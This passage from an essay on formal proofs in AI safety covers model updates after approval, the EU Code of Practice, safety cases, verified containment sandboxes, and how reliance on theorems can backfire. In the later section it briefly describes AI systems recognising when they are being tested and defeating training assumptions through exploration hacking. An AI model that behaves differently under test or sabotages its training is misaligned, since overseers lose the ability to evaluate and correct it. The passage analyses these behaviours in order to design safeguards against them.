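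AI systems also change after approval. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many applications use a model that another company can update without notice. A theorem about one version's parameters doesn't cover the next version, but one about the sandbox still holds after the update if the sandbox hasn't changed.

### What regulators ask for

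Proof has a small role in the rules for AI so far. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), companies analyse each large-scale risk by gathering background information, evaluating the model, modelling the risk, estimating it, and monitoring the model after release. A theorem could contribute to the modelling or the estimate, but proof isn't one of the five elements. Signing the code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

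The code allows for proofs. Companies that achieve equal or better safety by a more efficient method should get recognition for advancing the state of the art. All companies must also review their safety framework at least once a year after releasing a model, and sooner if they have reason to think it no longer works. A company that relied on a theorem would therefore have to respond when an assumption failed.

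Company policies that call for safety cases, such as Google DeepMind's, don't require theorems either, because a safety case can rest on other evidence. Lee and colleagues list formal methods as one of seven kinds of evidence. Regulators in other fields have gone further. Bloomfield and Littlewood describe a 1997 British defence standard that suggested supporting claims about safety-critical software with both a logical proof and statistical tests.

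A law requiring a formal guarantee of alignment would be premature, since nobody could write the specification into it. Requiring proofs about containment software is more realistic, because seL4 and the OSS-Verify libraries show that developers can produce them. The rule would still have to name the properties to be proved, because a company could otherwise comply by proving only that its sandbox never crashes.

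### Relying on theorems more, or less

The best reason to rely more on theorems is that tests may become less informative as AI systems get better at recognizing when they are being tested. A containment proof like seL4's holds whatever the contained program's goals are. People who rely on tests also make assumptions, such as that the tests resemble real use, but often leave them unwritten. A theorem at least provides a list of assumptions to check, as it did for Fonseca and colleagues.

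Proofs about software used to take years of expert work, so it made sense for most developers to rely on tests. Now that AI models can write these proofs in weeks, a company with a powerful AI system has little excuse for containing it with unverified software when verified software exists.

This argument is much weaker for theorems about training, because a system can make their assumptions about training false by exploration hacking. These theorems therefore depend on the system's cooperation.

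One argument for relying less on theorems is that people prove what they know how to formalize, which may have little to do with the main danger. Turner made this complaint about work on optimal policies. The problem gets worse when proofs are easy to produce, because a company can have an AI model try specifications until it finds one that the company's product satisfies. The existence of a theorem is then weak evidence of safety, even if the proof is sound.

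A theorem can also do harm if developers use it to replace other precautions. Suppose careful monitoring alone would keep the risk of a disaster at 2%. Adding a theorem that rules out the disaster, and that applies with probability 0.9 whether or not the monitoring works, reduces the risk to 0.2%. But if the developers drop the monitoring because they have the theorem, and the risk without either is 20%, the risk is 2% again. If the theorem applies with probability only 0.8, the risk is 4%, twice what it was with monitoring alone. Anyone reviewing such a deployment should ask the developers which precautions they would have kept without the theorem.
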